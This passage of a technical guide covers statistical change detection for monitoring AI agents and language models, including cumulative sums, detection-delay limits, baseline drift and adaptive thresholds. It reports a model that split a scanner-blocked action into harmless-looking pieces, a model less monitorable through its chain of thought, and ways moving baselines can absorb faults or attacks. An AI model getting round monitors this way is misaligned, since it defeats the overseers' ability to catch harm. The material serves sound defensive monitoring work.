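| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm at case 12, the fifth case after the change. The Shewhart rule never does, because no z in the series reaches 3. Lowering its limit to 2 would cause a false alarm at case 4 and still give no true alarm until case 13, where z is 2.04.

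The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, usually taken as the case after the sum was last at zero. Here that is case 2, which is six cases too early because the sum came close to zero by case 7 without reaching it. Someone investigating an alarm can use the estimate as a place to start reading the log.

### Run length and detection delay

A monitor's average run length is the mean number of normal cases before a false alarm, and its detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h increases both.

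The textbook compares the three-sigma Shewhart rule with a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first row gives average run lengths, and the other rows give mean delays.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart rule, and it raises slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart rule is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both. Operators of AI agents have a stronger reason to run both, since one very harmful action may do all its damage before the sum has time to grow.

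These figures are for a two-sided chart, which uses a second sum to detect falls in the mean. Only high anomaly scores are a concern, so a monitor can drop the second sum, which doubles the average run length to about 930 with the same k and h. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would then get roughly one false alarm a day.

The best k is half the size of the shift the operator most wants to catch. A larger k makes the monitor better at detecting large shifts and worse at detecting small ones. Bourazas points out that the upper half of the Shewhart rule is a cumulative sum with k = 3 and h = 0, which suits a shift of six standard deviations.

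Raising h can greatly reduce false alarms with a fairly small increase in detection delay. When k is 0.5, raising h by 1 multiplies the average run length between false alarms by about 2.7, but adds only about two cases to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

After repairing a fault, an operator may want extra sensitivity in case the repair didn't work. For a shift of one standard deviation, starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero cuts the mean delay from 10.4 cases to 6.35, while the average run length when there is no shift falls only from 465 to 430.

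A monitor can raise an alarm even when the mean hasn't risen. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided sum has an average run length of 200. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the sum raises an alarm after about 15 cases on average. A new group of users whose sessions vary more could have this effect on a monitor. Determining whether a change is harmful requires other evidence, such as labelled samples.

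### The fastest possible alarm

Suppose an operator insists on an average run length of at least γ. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that this limits how quickly any method can detect a change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes how he measured delay by the worst case, over every time at which the change might happen. The worst case also covers every possible series of scores before the change. For large γ, the shortest achievable delay is about

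ln(γ) / D,

where D is the information that each case carries about the change.

Let p₀ be the distribution of scores before the change and p₁ the distribution after it. The evidence in a score x is ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)), which is positive if x is more likely after the change than before. D is the average of this evidence over cases after the change, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Keeping false alarms as rare as one in γ requires about ln(γ) nats of evidence before an alarm, and each case after the change adds D nats on average.

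For a bell curve whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the evidence in one case is δ(z − δ/2). If δ is 1, this is z − 0.5, which is what Page's formula adds to the sum when k is 0.5. The cumulative sum is therefore a running total of evidence, which is why the best k is half the shift. After the change, the average evidence per case is D = δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

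The formula is approximate. With γ = 930 and δ = 1, it gives 6.8 / 0.5 = 13.7 cases, but the cumulative sum needs only about 10.4. The difference is a constant that the formula leaves out, about 3.4 cases in this example, which matters less as γ grows. At γ = 1,000,000, the formula gives 27.6 cases and the cumulative sum needs about 24.2.

Lorden proved that Page's method reaches the limit as γ becomes very large. Moustakides later proved that if p₀ and p₁ are known, no method does better than Page's at any γ by Lorden's measure, as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts. An operator rarely knows p₁, because nobody can say in advance how an agent will go wrong. Lorden's measure is also pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful data before the change, according to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). Pollak proposed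 averaging over that data instead, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes.

### When each score depends on the last

All of these run lengths are for independent scores. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores reduces a cumulative sum's average run length from a nominal 200 to 38, because one high score tends to be followed by others. A correlation of −0.5 raises it to 743.

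An agent's successive scores are likely to be positively correlated. For example, a difficult task may need more tool calls at every step. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each normal score from earlier ones, then add up the prediction errors instead of the scores. If the model fits well, the errors are nearly independent and the usual tables apply again.

### Detecting a hallucination as it begins

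A hallucination is a statement that a language model has made up. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) asks how many hallucinated tokens a reader would see before a monitor raised an alarm.

The study uses RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination. The onset is the first hallucinated token in an answer. A token is hallucinated about 0.4% of the time after a correct token and 91% of the time after a hallucinated one. Hallucinated passages therefore last about 11 tokens on average, so it makes sense to treat the onset as a lasting change.

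Each token has 33 measurements, including the probability that the writing model gave it. Itkin estimates that together they provide 3.5 nats of information per token about whether a hallucination has begun. For an average run length of 100 tokens (a false-alarm rate of 1% per token), Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of ln(100) / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens. A second way of estimating the information gives 1.6. The formula was off by several cases at γ = 930 in the earlier example, so 1.3 tokens is a rough guide.

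Real detectors were far slower. Itkin set each one to the same average run length of 100 tokens:

| Detector | Mean delay among onsets caught (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 | 24% |

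A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and updates an internal summary, so it can accumulate evidence without an explicit sum. The two versions of this network took between 11 and 14 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 31 for the linear classifier. But a hallucinated passage lasts only about 11 tokens on average, so many of these alarms would come after the passage had ended.

The mean delay also leaves out every onset that the detector missed. The fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, and every detector except the decision trees caught less than a third. Itkin therefore calculated a second delay, which counts each missed onset as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer. This second delay was between 56 and 66 tokens.

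Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing it with decision trees, which also judge one token at a time, saved 12.9 tokens. Adding a cumulative sum to the trees saved another 4.5, and switching to the recurrent network saved a further 1.9, which could be due to chance.

The recurrent network's delay was still about nine times the 1.3-token limit. Its score carried only 0.78 nats of the 3.5, which would give a delay of ln(100) / 0.78 = 5.9 tokens if scores were independent. But neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the actual delay was about twice as long.

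A cumulative sum seems unable to easily use much of the missing information, because it responds mainly to a change in the mean, while hallucinations mostly changed how widely the measurements varied. The change in their means carried only 0.40 nats. Itkin also tried measuring whether the model's other answers to the same request contradicted the text. This added an estimated 0.83 nats but didn't make detection faster. All of these results come from one collection and cover only the first hallucination in each answer.

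### False alarms per token and per document

The 1% false-alarm rate here applies to each token, and an answer has about 120 tokens. If false alarms were independent across tokens, about 70% of clean answers (1 − 0.99^120) would have at least one, which few users would tolerate.

For only 1% of clean answers to raise a false alarm, the rate per token has to be about 0.01 / 120 = 0.00008, which means an average run length of about 12,000 tokens instead of 100. The delay given by Lorden's formula rises only from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of the run length. Itkin reports results for run lengths only up to 200, so we don't know how real detectors would perform at 12,000.

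The frequent false alarms also make the catch rates hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor ignores the text and raises alarms at random, once every 100 tokens on average. If onsets are spread evenly over answers of 120 tokens, its first alarm comes after the onset in 28% of cases, with a mean delay of 36 tokens. The linear classifier is barely better, at 31% and 30.8 tokens. The recurrent network is clearly faster than the random monitor but doesn't catch more onsets.

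An operator of agents has to make the same distinction between actions and sessions. It is usually safer to choose a rate for whole sessions and derive the limit from that.

### Adding up an agent's steps

Dubey (2026) built such a monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. It reads a log of each step, including the text the agent produced, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and which tools it called. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's measurements, and the monitor keeps a cumulative sum of the prediction errors for each type of measurement. Dubey records the highest value the sums reach in each healthy run, then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of those runs exceed it.

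Dubey compared this monitor with a Mahalanobis distance that judged each step separately, using 1,002 runs with deliberately inserted faults. The benefit depended on how many steps remained after the fault began:

| Steps after the fault began | Extra share of faults caught |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

The two monitors also used different scores, so accumulation may not explain the whole difference. But we would expect this pattern from a sum that needs several cases to grow.

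Many faults leave too little time for weak evidence to add up. In a collection of agent runs that Dubey didn't build, 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset. With the limit set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures there. Its AUROC of 0.745 was much better than chance, so part of the problem was that the limit didn't suit the new data.

The baseline didn't transfer between models either. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model doing the same tasks, it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527. Calibrating it on the Llama model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

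Adding up scores also doesn't help if the score doesn't respond to the fault. When an agent made up a figure, its sums stayed flat because nothing else about its behaviour had changed. A simpler program that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results could catch this. On the same runs, that program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026), a very small study of attacks spread over many steps, likewise concludes that adding up scores can strengthen a signal already present in single scores but can't create one.

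### Monitoring whole interactions

Xie argues for applying this approach to deployed language models in general. Operators usually check whether a single answer is good. Xie proposes that they also check whether the system's behaviour has changed, and that they monitor the whole interaction, since each exchange depends on earlier ones.

The score for one exchange can then depend on everything that came before it. For example, a refusal might get a low score by itself but a high one if the model answered the same question ten minutes earlier. The score can also reflect how often users correct the model, or the model's error rate for one group of users. Xie prefers to base the score on records of what users and tools can observe, because activations differ from one model to the next.

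False alarms build up when an operator repeats a test after each new batch of sessions, so Xie recommends methods whose statistical guarantees hold however often the operator checks. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the monitor, switch to a fallback system, ask a person to review the case, or suspend one feature.

Xie's article makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, but it is worth taking seriously in practice because agents' faults can be collective anomalies. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records and saves the results to a working file. Both steps are reasonable, but if the agent then shares the file, private details may go to everyone on the team.

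*SafetyDrift* estimates the probability that an agent will eventually break a safety rule, based on the agent's current state. In its tests, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. At those rates, if 2% of sessions led to a violation, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

The monitor also has to act at the right time. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 agent sessions for testing monitors, treats this as a separate skill from noticing the risk. Stopping an agent too early disrupts normal work, but waiting too long may allow irreversible harm.

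OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a deployed monitor that covers whole sessions. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked an action the model was attempting, so the model split it into pieces that would each pass the scanner. OpenAI paused access and built this monitor, which checks the developing sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

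A cumulative sum of ordinary anomaly scores might not have caught the divided action. If each piece looked normal, its score would have added little or nothing to the sum. A monitor that evaluates what the pieces do together has a better chance of catching it.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI describes everything they missed as low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It gives no false-alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

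## Updating the baseline when the system changes

If a new model version makes every session one tool call longer, a cumulative sum will keep raising alarms until somebody updates the baseline, even though the agent is working properly. But updating the baseline can also hide a fault by making it part of what counts as normal, so the operator should first find out what changed.

### Causes of drift and the traces they leave

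*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, prompt templates and reference documents can all change behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code. A company's code history is therefore an incomplete guide to what happened. Other records may show more:

| Cause | Trace |
|---|---|
| New users or tasks | Requests differ from earlier ones, but old requests still get the same replies |
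| New model version | Scores move in many contexts at once, and old requests get different replies |
| Changed prompts or tools | Scores jump just after a configuration change, or calls to one tool start to fail |
| Growing memory | Prompts get longer and scores move with their length, while agents with empty memories behave as before |
| Changed retrieval source | Many retrieved documents come from new sources or carry different dates |
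| Changed monitor | Old replies get different scores |

Saved cases help to tell these apart. The operator can score a set of old replies again, and if the scores differ, the monitor has changed. If they don't, the operator can send old requests to the current system. Different replies point to the model, its prompts, its tools, its memory or its documents, and unchanged replies point to new users or tasks. (A language model can answer the same request differently on two runs, so only a difference larger than usual counts.)

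Without such tests, a new version can go unnoticed. In March 2023, developers found that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and no production monitor had raised an alarm. The paper recommends tracking the length of replies and their similarity to earlier ones. It also warns that longer prompts can steadily lower the quality of replies, which matters for an agent that adds notes to its memory after every session.

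*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests whether a program can detect when an agent's written instructions for a tool have gone out of date, for instance because the tool has a new web address, login method or data format. The test set also includes harmless edits to comments and examples, because a monitor that flagged every edit would raise too many false alarms.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a retrieval example in which a faulty update fills a legal agent's document index with outdated case law, and the agent then cites rulings that no longer apply. Its replies may look ordinary, so the paper suggests recording the index's version and date, and raising an alarm if, for example, 80% of the retrieved text suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

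Changes to the monitor are easy to overlook. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured how strongly its judgements shaped an agent that adapts to them. This effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same procedure with the same named version of GPT-4o gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That may be right, but this is a single case, and an evaluator that had stopped returning usable scores could also produce eight exact zeros.

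*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how a low token limit can make a monitor fail. Some monitors are reasoning models, which use tokens to reason before they answer. If the limit is too low, they return nothing, and the software may record a default score instead. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 gave valid scores half of the time with 46 tokens for harmless prompts, but needed 117 to do so for harmful prompts with an attack string attached. With a limit between those values, the monitor would fail mostly on the attacks. Operators should count an empty answer as a monitor failure.

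### When a new version changes the signal

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a significant drop in monitorability for most output lengths.

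OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On its own, such a drop could mean either that the new model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions and the monitor catches 80% of them, correctly flagging 0.8% of all sessions. That figure would fall to 0.4% if the next version misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved as often as before but the monitor caught only 40%.

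OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope. The evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to. Astra may both behave better and be better at evading monitors. But a new baseline built from its sessions can only restore the intended false-alarm rate. To check whether the monitor has lost sensitivity, an operator needs examples of the new version misbehaving.

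### Restarting after a release

When the operator knows about a release, the simplest method is to start again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets out a procedure for agents whose provider has released a new model:

1. Suspend the agent.
2. Discard the old baseline and clear the store of recent cases.
3. Run the new version through validation and build a new baseline from the results.
4. Return the agent to service only if it passes.

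Building a new baseline after a system change prevents old and new behaviour from mixing, but it takes time. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001, a conformal threshold needs at least 999 normal cases, which is about five days' work for an agent with 200 sessions a day. If the agent is suspended while the baseline is built, it has no live sessions, so those cases must come from test tasks or copies of real requests, and test tasks may be unlike the real work.

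*RADE* (2026) suggests a quick check to run at every update. The operator sends a fixed set of requests to both versions and calculates

D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes,

where the outcomes are, for example, to answer, decline, ask a person or authorise an action. If 15 of 500 requests have a different outcome, D is 3%, and somebody should read those 15. A nonzero D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may have corrected a mistake. D can also be zero when the answers have got worse, because it ignores their content.

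Neither procedure starts if the provider doesn't announce the release. The operator then has to detect the change, and a fixed baseline is useful for this. Leong's detector keeps a frozen set of reference scores and compares it with the latest 100 or 200 scores. At each possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares is too wide. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.3, the largest gap is at least 30 percentage points.

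The detector found 86.8% of the changes that Leong inserted, which were large and mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. With windows of 100, it took about 40 cases on average to detect a change. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until the detector was recalibrated on representative traffic.

### Rolling windows and exponential weighting

A rolling baseline uses only the most recent W cases. When a new case arrives, the monitor adds it, drops the oldest one, and recalculates the mean, standard deviation and threshold.

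Suppose a mail agent averages 4 tool calls a session with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. A new version then raises the average to 8 and leaves the spread as it was. If W is 100 and every session enters the window, the expected values are:

| Sessions since the change | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
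| 10 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 12.7 |
| 70 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The threshold overshoots because a window that contains sessions from both before and after the change has a large spread. A session with 12 calls would raise an alarm before the change and again once the window had been replaced, but not between about the 37th and the 93rd session after the change. An operator who knows when the change happened can avoid this gap by restarting the baseline.

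Exponential weighting gives each case a little less weight than the one after it. The monitor updates its mean, m, with each new score, x:

m_new = (1 − λ) · m_old + λ · x.

An exponentially weighted mean needs to store only its current value, m, and the variance can be tracked in the same way. If each new case has weight λ = 0.05, the mean covers half of a sudden change after 14 cases and 90% after 45. For normal independent scores, it is about as steady as the mean of a 39-case window. That window takes 20 cases to cover half of the change but covers all of it after 39, when the weighted mean has covered 86%. Old cases never quite drop out of the weighted mean, which is a problem if some of them were attacks.

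### Adaptive windowing

With both of these methods, the operator has to guess how fast the system will change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes a method that adjusts the length of the window based on the data. The window grows while nothing seems to change. After each new case, the method tries to divide the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops old cases until no such division remains.

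For scores between 0 and 1, a common form of the limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, n is their total, and a smaller δ makes false detections rarer. Suppose the window holds 400 cases with a mean of 0.2, the mean then jumps to 0.5, and δ is 0.01. The method will start to drop the old cases after about 80 new ones. With a jump half as large, to 0.35, it would take about 1,100 new cases.

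After a large sudden change, adaptive windowing in effect restarts the baseline automatically. But this leaves the monitor with a short window, and 80 cases are too few to set a strict threshold. Adaptive windowing also compares only means, so it would miss an agent whose sessions became more varied around the same average.

### Changes that come back every week

All of these methods assume that old cases become less useful with age. This assumption is wrong for a seasonal pattern, for example if mail sessions average 4 calls on weekdays and 8 at weekends.

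A rolling window of 100 sessions compares Saturday morning with Friday, so the switch between weekdays and weekends disrupts its threshold twice a week. Exponential weighting with λ = 0.05 adapts faster, but it also has to adapt twice a week. Adaptive windowing may drop the weekday cases every Saturday and the weekend cases every Monday, just before they would be useful again. A window of 700 sessions covers the whole week, but pooling the two kinds of day gives a mean of 5.1, a standard deviation of 2.1 and a threshold of 11.3, so a weekday session with 11 calls passes. Restarting doesn't help either, because a baseline built from Monday to Friday will be wrong on Saturday.

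The remedy is to treat the kind of day as part of the context and keep a separate baseline for each kind. The weekend baseline receives 200 of the 700 sessions a week, so after a new release it takes three and a half times as long as a single shared baseline to collect the same number of cases.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the choice of cases open and adjust the alarm level instead. In a monitor, the method would work as follows. Let a be the intended alarm rate and a_t the level in use at case t, so that the monitor raises an alarm if the case's conformal p-value is at most a_t. After each case,

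a_(t+1) = a_t + g · (a − alarm_t),

where alarm_t is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't. The step size g determines how fast the level moves. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, because it gave fairly stable levels that could still follow the changes in their data.

With a = 0.01 and g = 0.005, a case without an alarm raises the level by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. An alarm lowers it by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495, which is 99 times as much.

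| Case | Level in use | Alarm | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01000 | No | 0.01005 |
| 2 | 0.01005 | No | 0.01010 |
| 3 | 0.01010 | Yes | 0.00515 |
| 4 | 0.00515 | Yes | 0.00020 |
| 5 | 0.00020 | No | 0.00025 |

A lower level means a higher score threshold. After two alarms in a row, the monitor is almost switched off, and the level takes another 195 cases without an alarm to return to 0.01.

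Gibbs and Candès proved that, whatever the data, the average alarm rate over T cases differs from a by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (T · g).

For 10,000 cases starting at a₁ = 0.01, the limit is (0.99 + 0.005) / (10,000 × 0.005) = 0.0199. This is about twice the target of 0.01, so the guarantee is still loose. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would take 199,000 cases.

Nearly all of that slack is below the target. Adding up the updates gives (a₁ − a_(T+1)) / g alarms above the target. The level can't fall below −g, so this is at most (0.01 + 0.005) / 0.005 = 3. In 10,000 cases, the monitor can therefore raise at most 103 alarms, whatever the agents do.

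### An outbreak that raises the threshold

This property suits the forecasts for which Gibbs and Candès designed the method. They predicted a range for each outcome and set alarm_t to 1 if the true outcome fell outside it. A forecaster who keeps missing should widen the range. In one test, they predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone. The fixed method fell well short of its 90% target when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed close to it.

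Repeated alarms may be correct. Suppose a monitor has 999 calibration cases and a level of 0.01, and an attack makes the next 1,000 sessions score higher than every calibration case. Each session has a p-value of 0.001, so a monitor with a fixed level would flag all 1,000. The adaptive monitor flags sessions 1, 2, 21 and 121, and then one in every hundred, for a total of 12, so its alarm rate of 1.2% looks normal.

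Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a version that moves the score threshold directly, raising it after an alarm and lowering it otherwise. If a fault raises all scores by δ and the step size is η, the fault adds only about δ/η alarms in total, however long it lasts. With a rise of 2 and a step size of 0.05, there are 40 extra alarms, and then the rate returns to its target. (A fault that grows slowly spreads its extra alarms out and is even harder to see.)

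The same effect appears in real model scores. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested an adaptive threshold on questions with ten possible answers. The system returns a set of answers and should miss the right one 10% of the time. After a shift to computer science questions, the adaptive system missed it 10.2% of the time, compared with 23.6% for a fixed threshold. The adaptive system kept its miss rate steady by returning larger sets, which averaged 8.5 of the ten answers. The shift was therefore barely visible in its miss rate, while the fixed threshold's errors set off an alarm.

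A fault still leaves evidence in the threshold. In Atarmla's version, the number of alarms in excess of the target number is exactly the change in the threshold divided by the step size. An operator using an adaptive method should therefore plot the threshold and investigate when it moves, even if the alarm rate looks right.

Updating only on cases that are probably normal would be better still. If reviewers check each alarm and the monitor skips the update for the ones they confirm, a real outbreak no longer raises the threshold. But reviews take time, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed feedback as an open problem. The monitor could hold its level steady until the reviews arrive.

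### Which cases may enter the baseline

Every rolling method also needs an admission rule, which decides which cases may enter the baseline. If the operator admits everything, a fault becomes normal once it has filled the window. (A few bad cases can also mask others before then.)

A baseline that excludes every flagged case can't adjust to a large but legitimate change. Suppose a new version of the mail agent opens every attachment, as users wanted, and averages 12 calls per session instead of 4. With an alarm threshold of 7, almost every session is flagged, so almost none enters the baseline and the alarms continue.

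Excluding flagged cases from the baseline raises the false-alarm rate even when the system hasn't changed. Deleting the highest calibration scores makes the threshold too low, and a rolling baseline repeats the deletion as new data replaces old. If the monitor leaves out the top 1% each time, the false-alarm rate after ten complete replacements of the window is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. The operator needs a way to return harmless flagged cases to the baseline.

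*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether unusual values should update the baseline. Its system forecasts a series of measurements and flags values far outside the forecast. Once enough later data is available, the language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives the values before and after each flagged one and labels it "keep" if a lasting change has begun or "remove" if it was a one-off event. The system then retrains the forecaster on the kept values and replaces the removed ones with their forecasts. In one example, a server's processor use jumps from about 30% to 95% and then settles near 60%, and the model labels the jump "keep".

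The rule checks whether a change lasts, but a lasting change can still be harmful. An intruder's program running on the server could produce the same readings, and the system would add them to its baseline.

Devireddy and Huang report that retraining improved the AUROC on most of their datasets. The largest gain was from 0.499 to 0.851, and the largest loss from 0.923 to 0.691. They suggest that losses often occurred where the original forecaster was already very good, but in eight of the ten worst cases the forecaster's original AUROC was 0.61 or lower. They compared the retrained system only with the original one, not with a version that admitted every flagged value, so we can't tell whether the language model's choices helped or whether any retraining would have done as well. The data were single series of numbers, so the results may not apply to agents' sessions.

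*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) adds a check after cases have been admitted to the baseline. The system warns a coding agent when a user's prompt resembles situations in which agents have made mistakes. Its baseline is a list of example sentences, some describing good practice and others describing mistakes. Each prompt's score is its similarity to the good examples minus its similarity to the bad ones. Users mark each alarm as true or false. After a false alarm, the system multiplies the weight of the bad example that caused it by 0.7 and adds the prompt to the good examples. After a true alarm, it multiplies that weight by 1.1 and adds the prompt to the bad examples.

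Before the new list replaces the old one, an evaluation gate tests both on the same prompts. It accepts the new list if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks any change in between as marginal.

This is a sensible design, but there is little evidence yet that it works. The test set has only 100 invented prompts, half of them good and half bad, which makes 2,500 pairs of one good and one bad prompt. A rise of 0.005 in AUROC is 12.5 pairs, so the system can pass the gate if a single bad prompt moves past 13 good ones. The reported AUROC of 0.923 is too favourable, as Wang acknowledges, because the last improvement, which raised it from 0.835, added examples based on test prompts that the system had got wrong. The paper's summary gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test says the results will come later. Wang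 hasn't yet measured how the feedback loop performs over months of real use.

Reviewers could admit flagged cases they judge harmless to the baseline, keep out the harmful ones, and hold the rest until someone reviews them. If they have time to review only one flagged case in five, chosen at random, each harmless one should count five times, or the baseline will still lose its highest scores. A gate could then check that the new baseline still catches a saved set of known attacks. The operator should also keep the old baseline and a list of the cases behind the new one, because a case that looked harmless may later turn out to have been part of an attack.

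## Gradual change that a moving baseline absorbs

Reviewing flagged cases before they enter the baseline works only if the monitor flags something. But a system can get worse so slowly that each case looks normal beside the ones just before it, and a rolling baseline then follows the decline. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this risk for agents with long-term memory, whose behaviour may drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

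### An error score that rises slowly

Suppose a mail agent saves notes after every session, and the notes slowly go out of date without anyone attacking the agent. A monitor gives each session an error score, and the average score rises by 0.005 standard deviations per session. The baseline is the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the last 200 sessions, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations from that mean.

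The sessions in the window are 100.5 sessions old on average, so the rolling mean lags behind the current average by 100.5 × 0.005, or about 0.5 standard deviations. The lag stays the same for as long as the rise continues. The table gives scores in standard deviations from the starting point and assumes independent scores on a bell curve:

| Session | Average score | Rolling mean | Alarm rate with a fixed baseline | Alarm rate with the rolling baseline |
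|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 600 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 98% | 0.5% |

After 1,000 sessions, the score is five standard deviations above where it began. The rolling monitor has raised about five alarms instead of the normal three, and few operators would notice the difference.

A longer window doesn't help much. It increases the baseline's lag, but it also includes more of the rise, which increases the standard deviation and therefore widens the limits. Once the rise has filled the window, the alarm rate stays below 1% regardless of the window's length.

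### Five agents that learn from one another

A fixed baseline would have caught this decline, but it also flags changes the operator wants. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulates a group of agents where both problems appear.

The group had five agents, each built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as today's weather. Each agent began with a different fifth of the answers and received updates only for its own changing questions. At every step, each agent picked another agent and asked it five questions, favouring those it hadn't asked recently.

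Agents that kept their first answer to a question soon fell to chance level, about 20% accuracy, on the changing questions. Agents that stored new answers and preferred recent ones did much better, so a healthy group has to keep changing.

Helm and colleagues reduced all of the group's answers to one number per step:

1. The method embeds each answer as a list of numbers, and averages the lists if an agent answers a question several times.
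2. For every pair of agents and times, the method measures how far apart their answers are. This includes comparing an agent with its own earlier self.
3. It gives each agent at each time a position on a line, so that the distances along the line match the measured ones as closely as possible.
4. It measures how far the whole group's positions at one time are from those at another, then places the times themselves on a second line. A time's position on that line is the tracked number.

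The first three steps come from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025), whose method needs only the agents' replies, not their activations. As described, the method needs the complete record before it can place any point in time on the line. To use it live, an operator would have to fix the positions using a reference period, and any fault during that period would distort later comparisons.

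Helm and colleagues then applied the Shewhart rule to the tracked number. When they used a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. The number stayed mostly within the limits when they used a rolling baseline of 200 steps instead.

### Why the alarms stop

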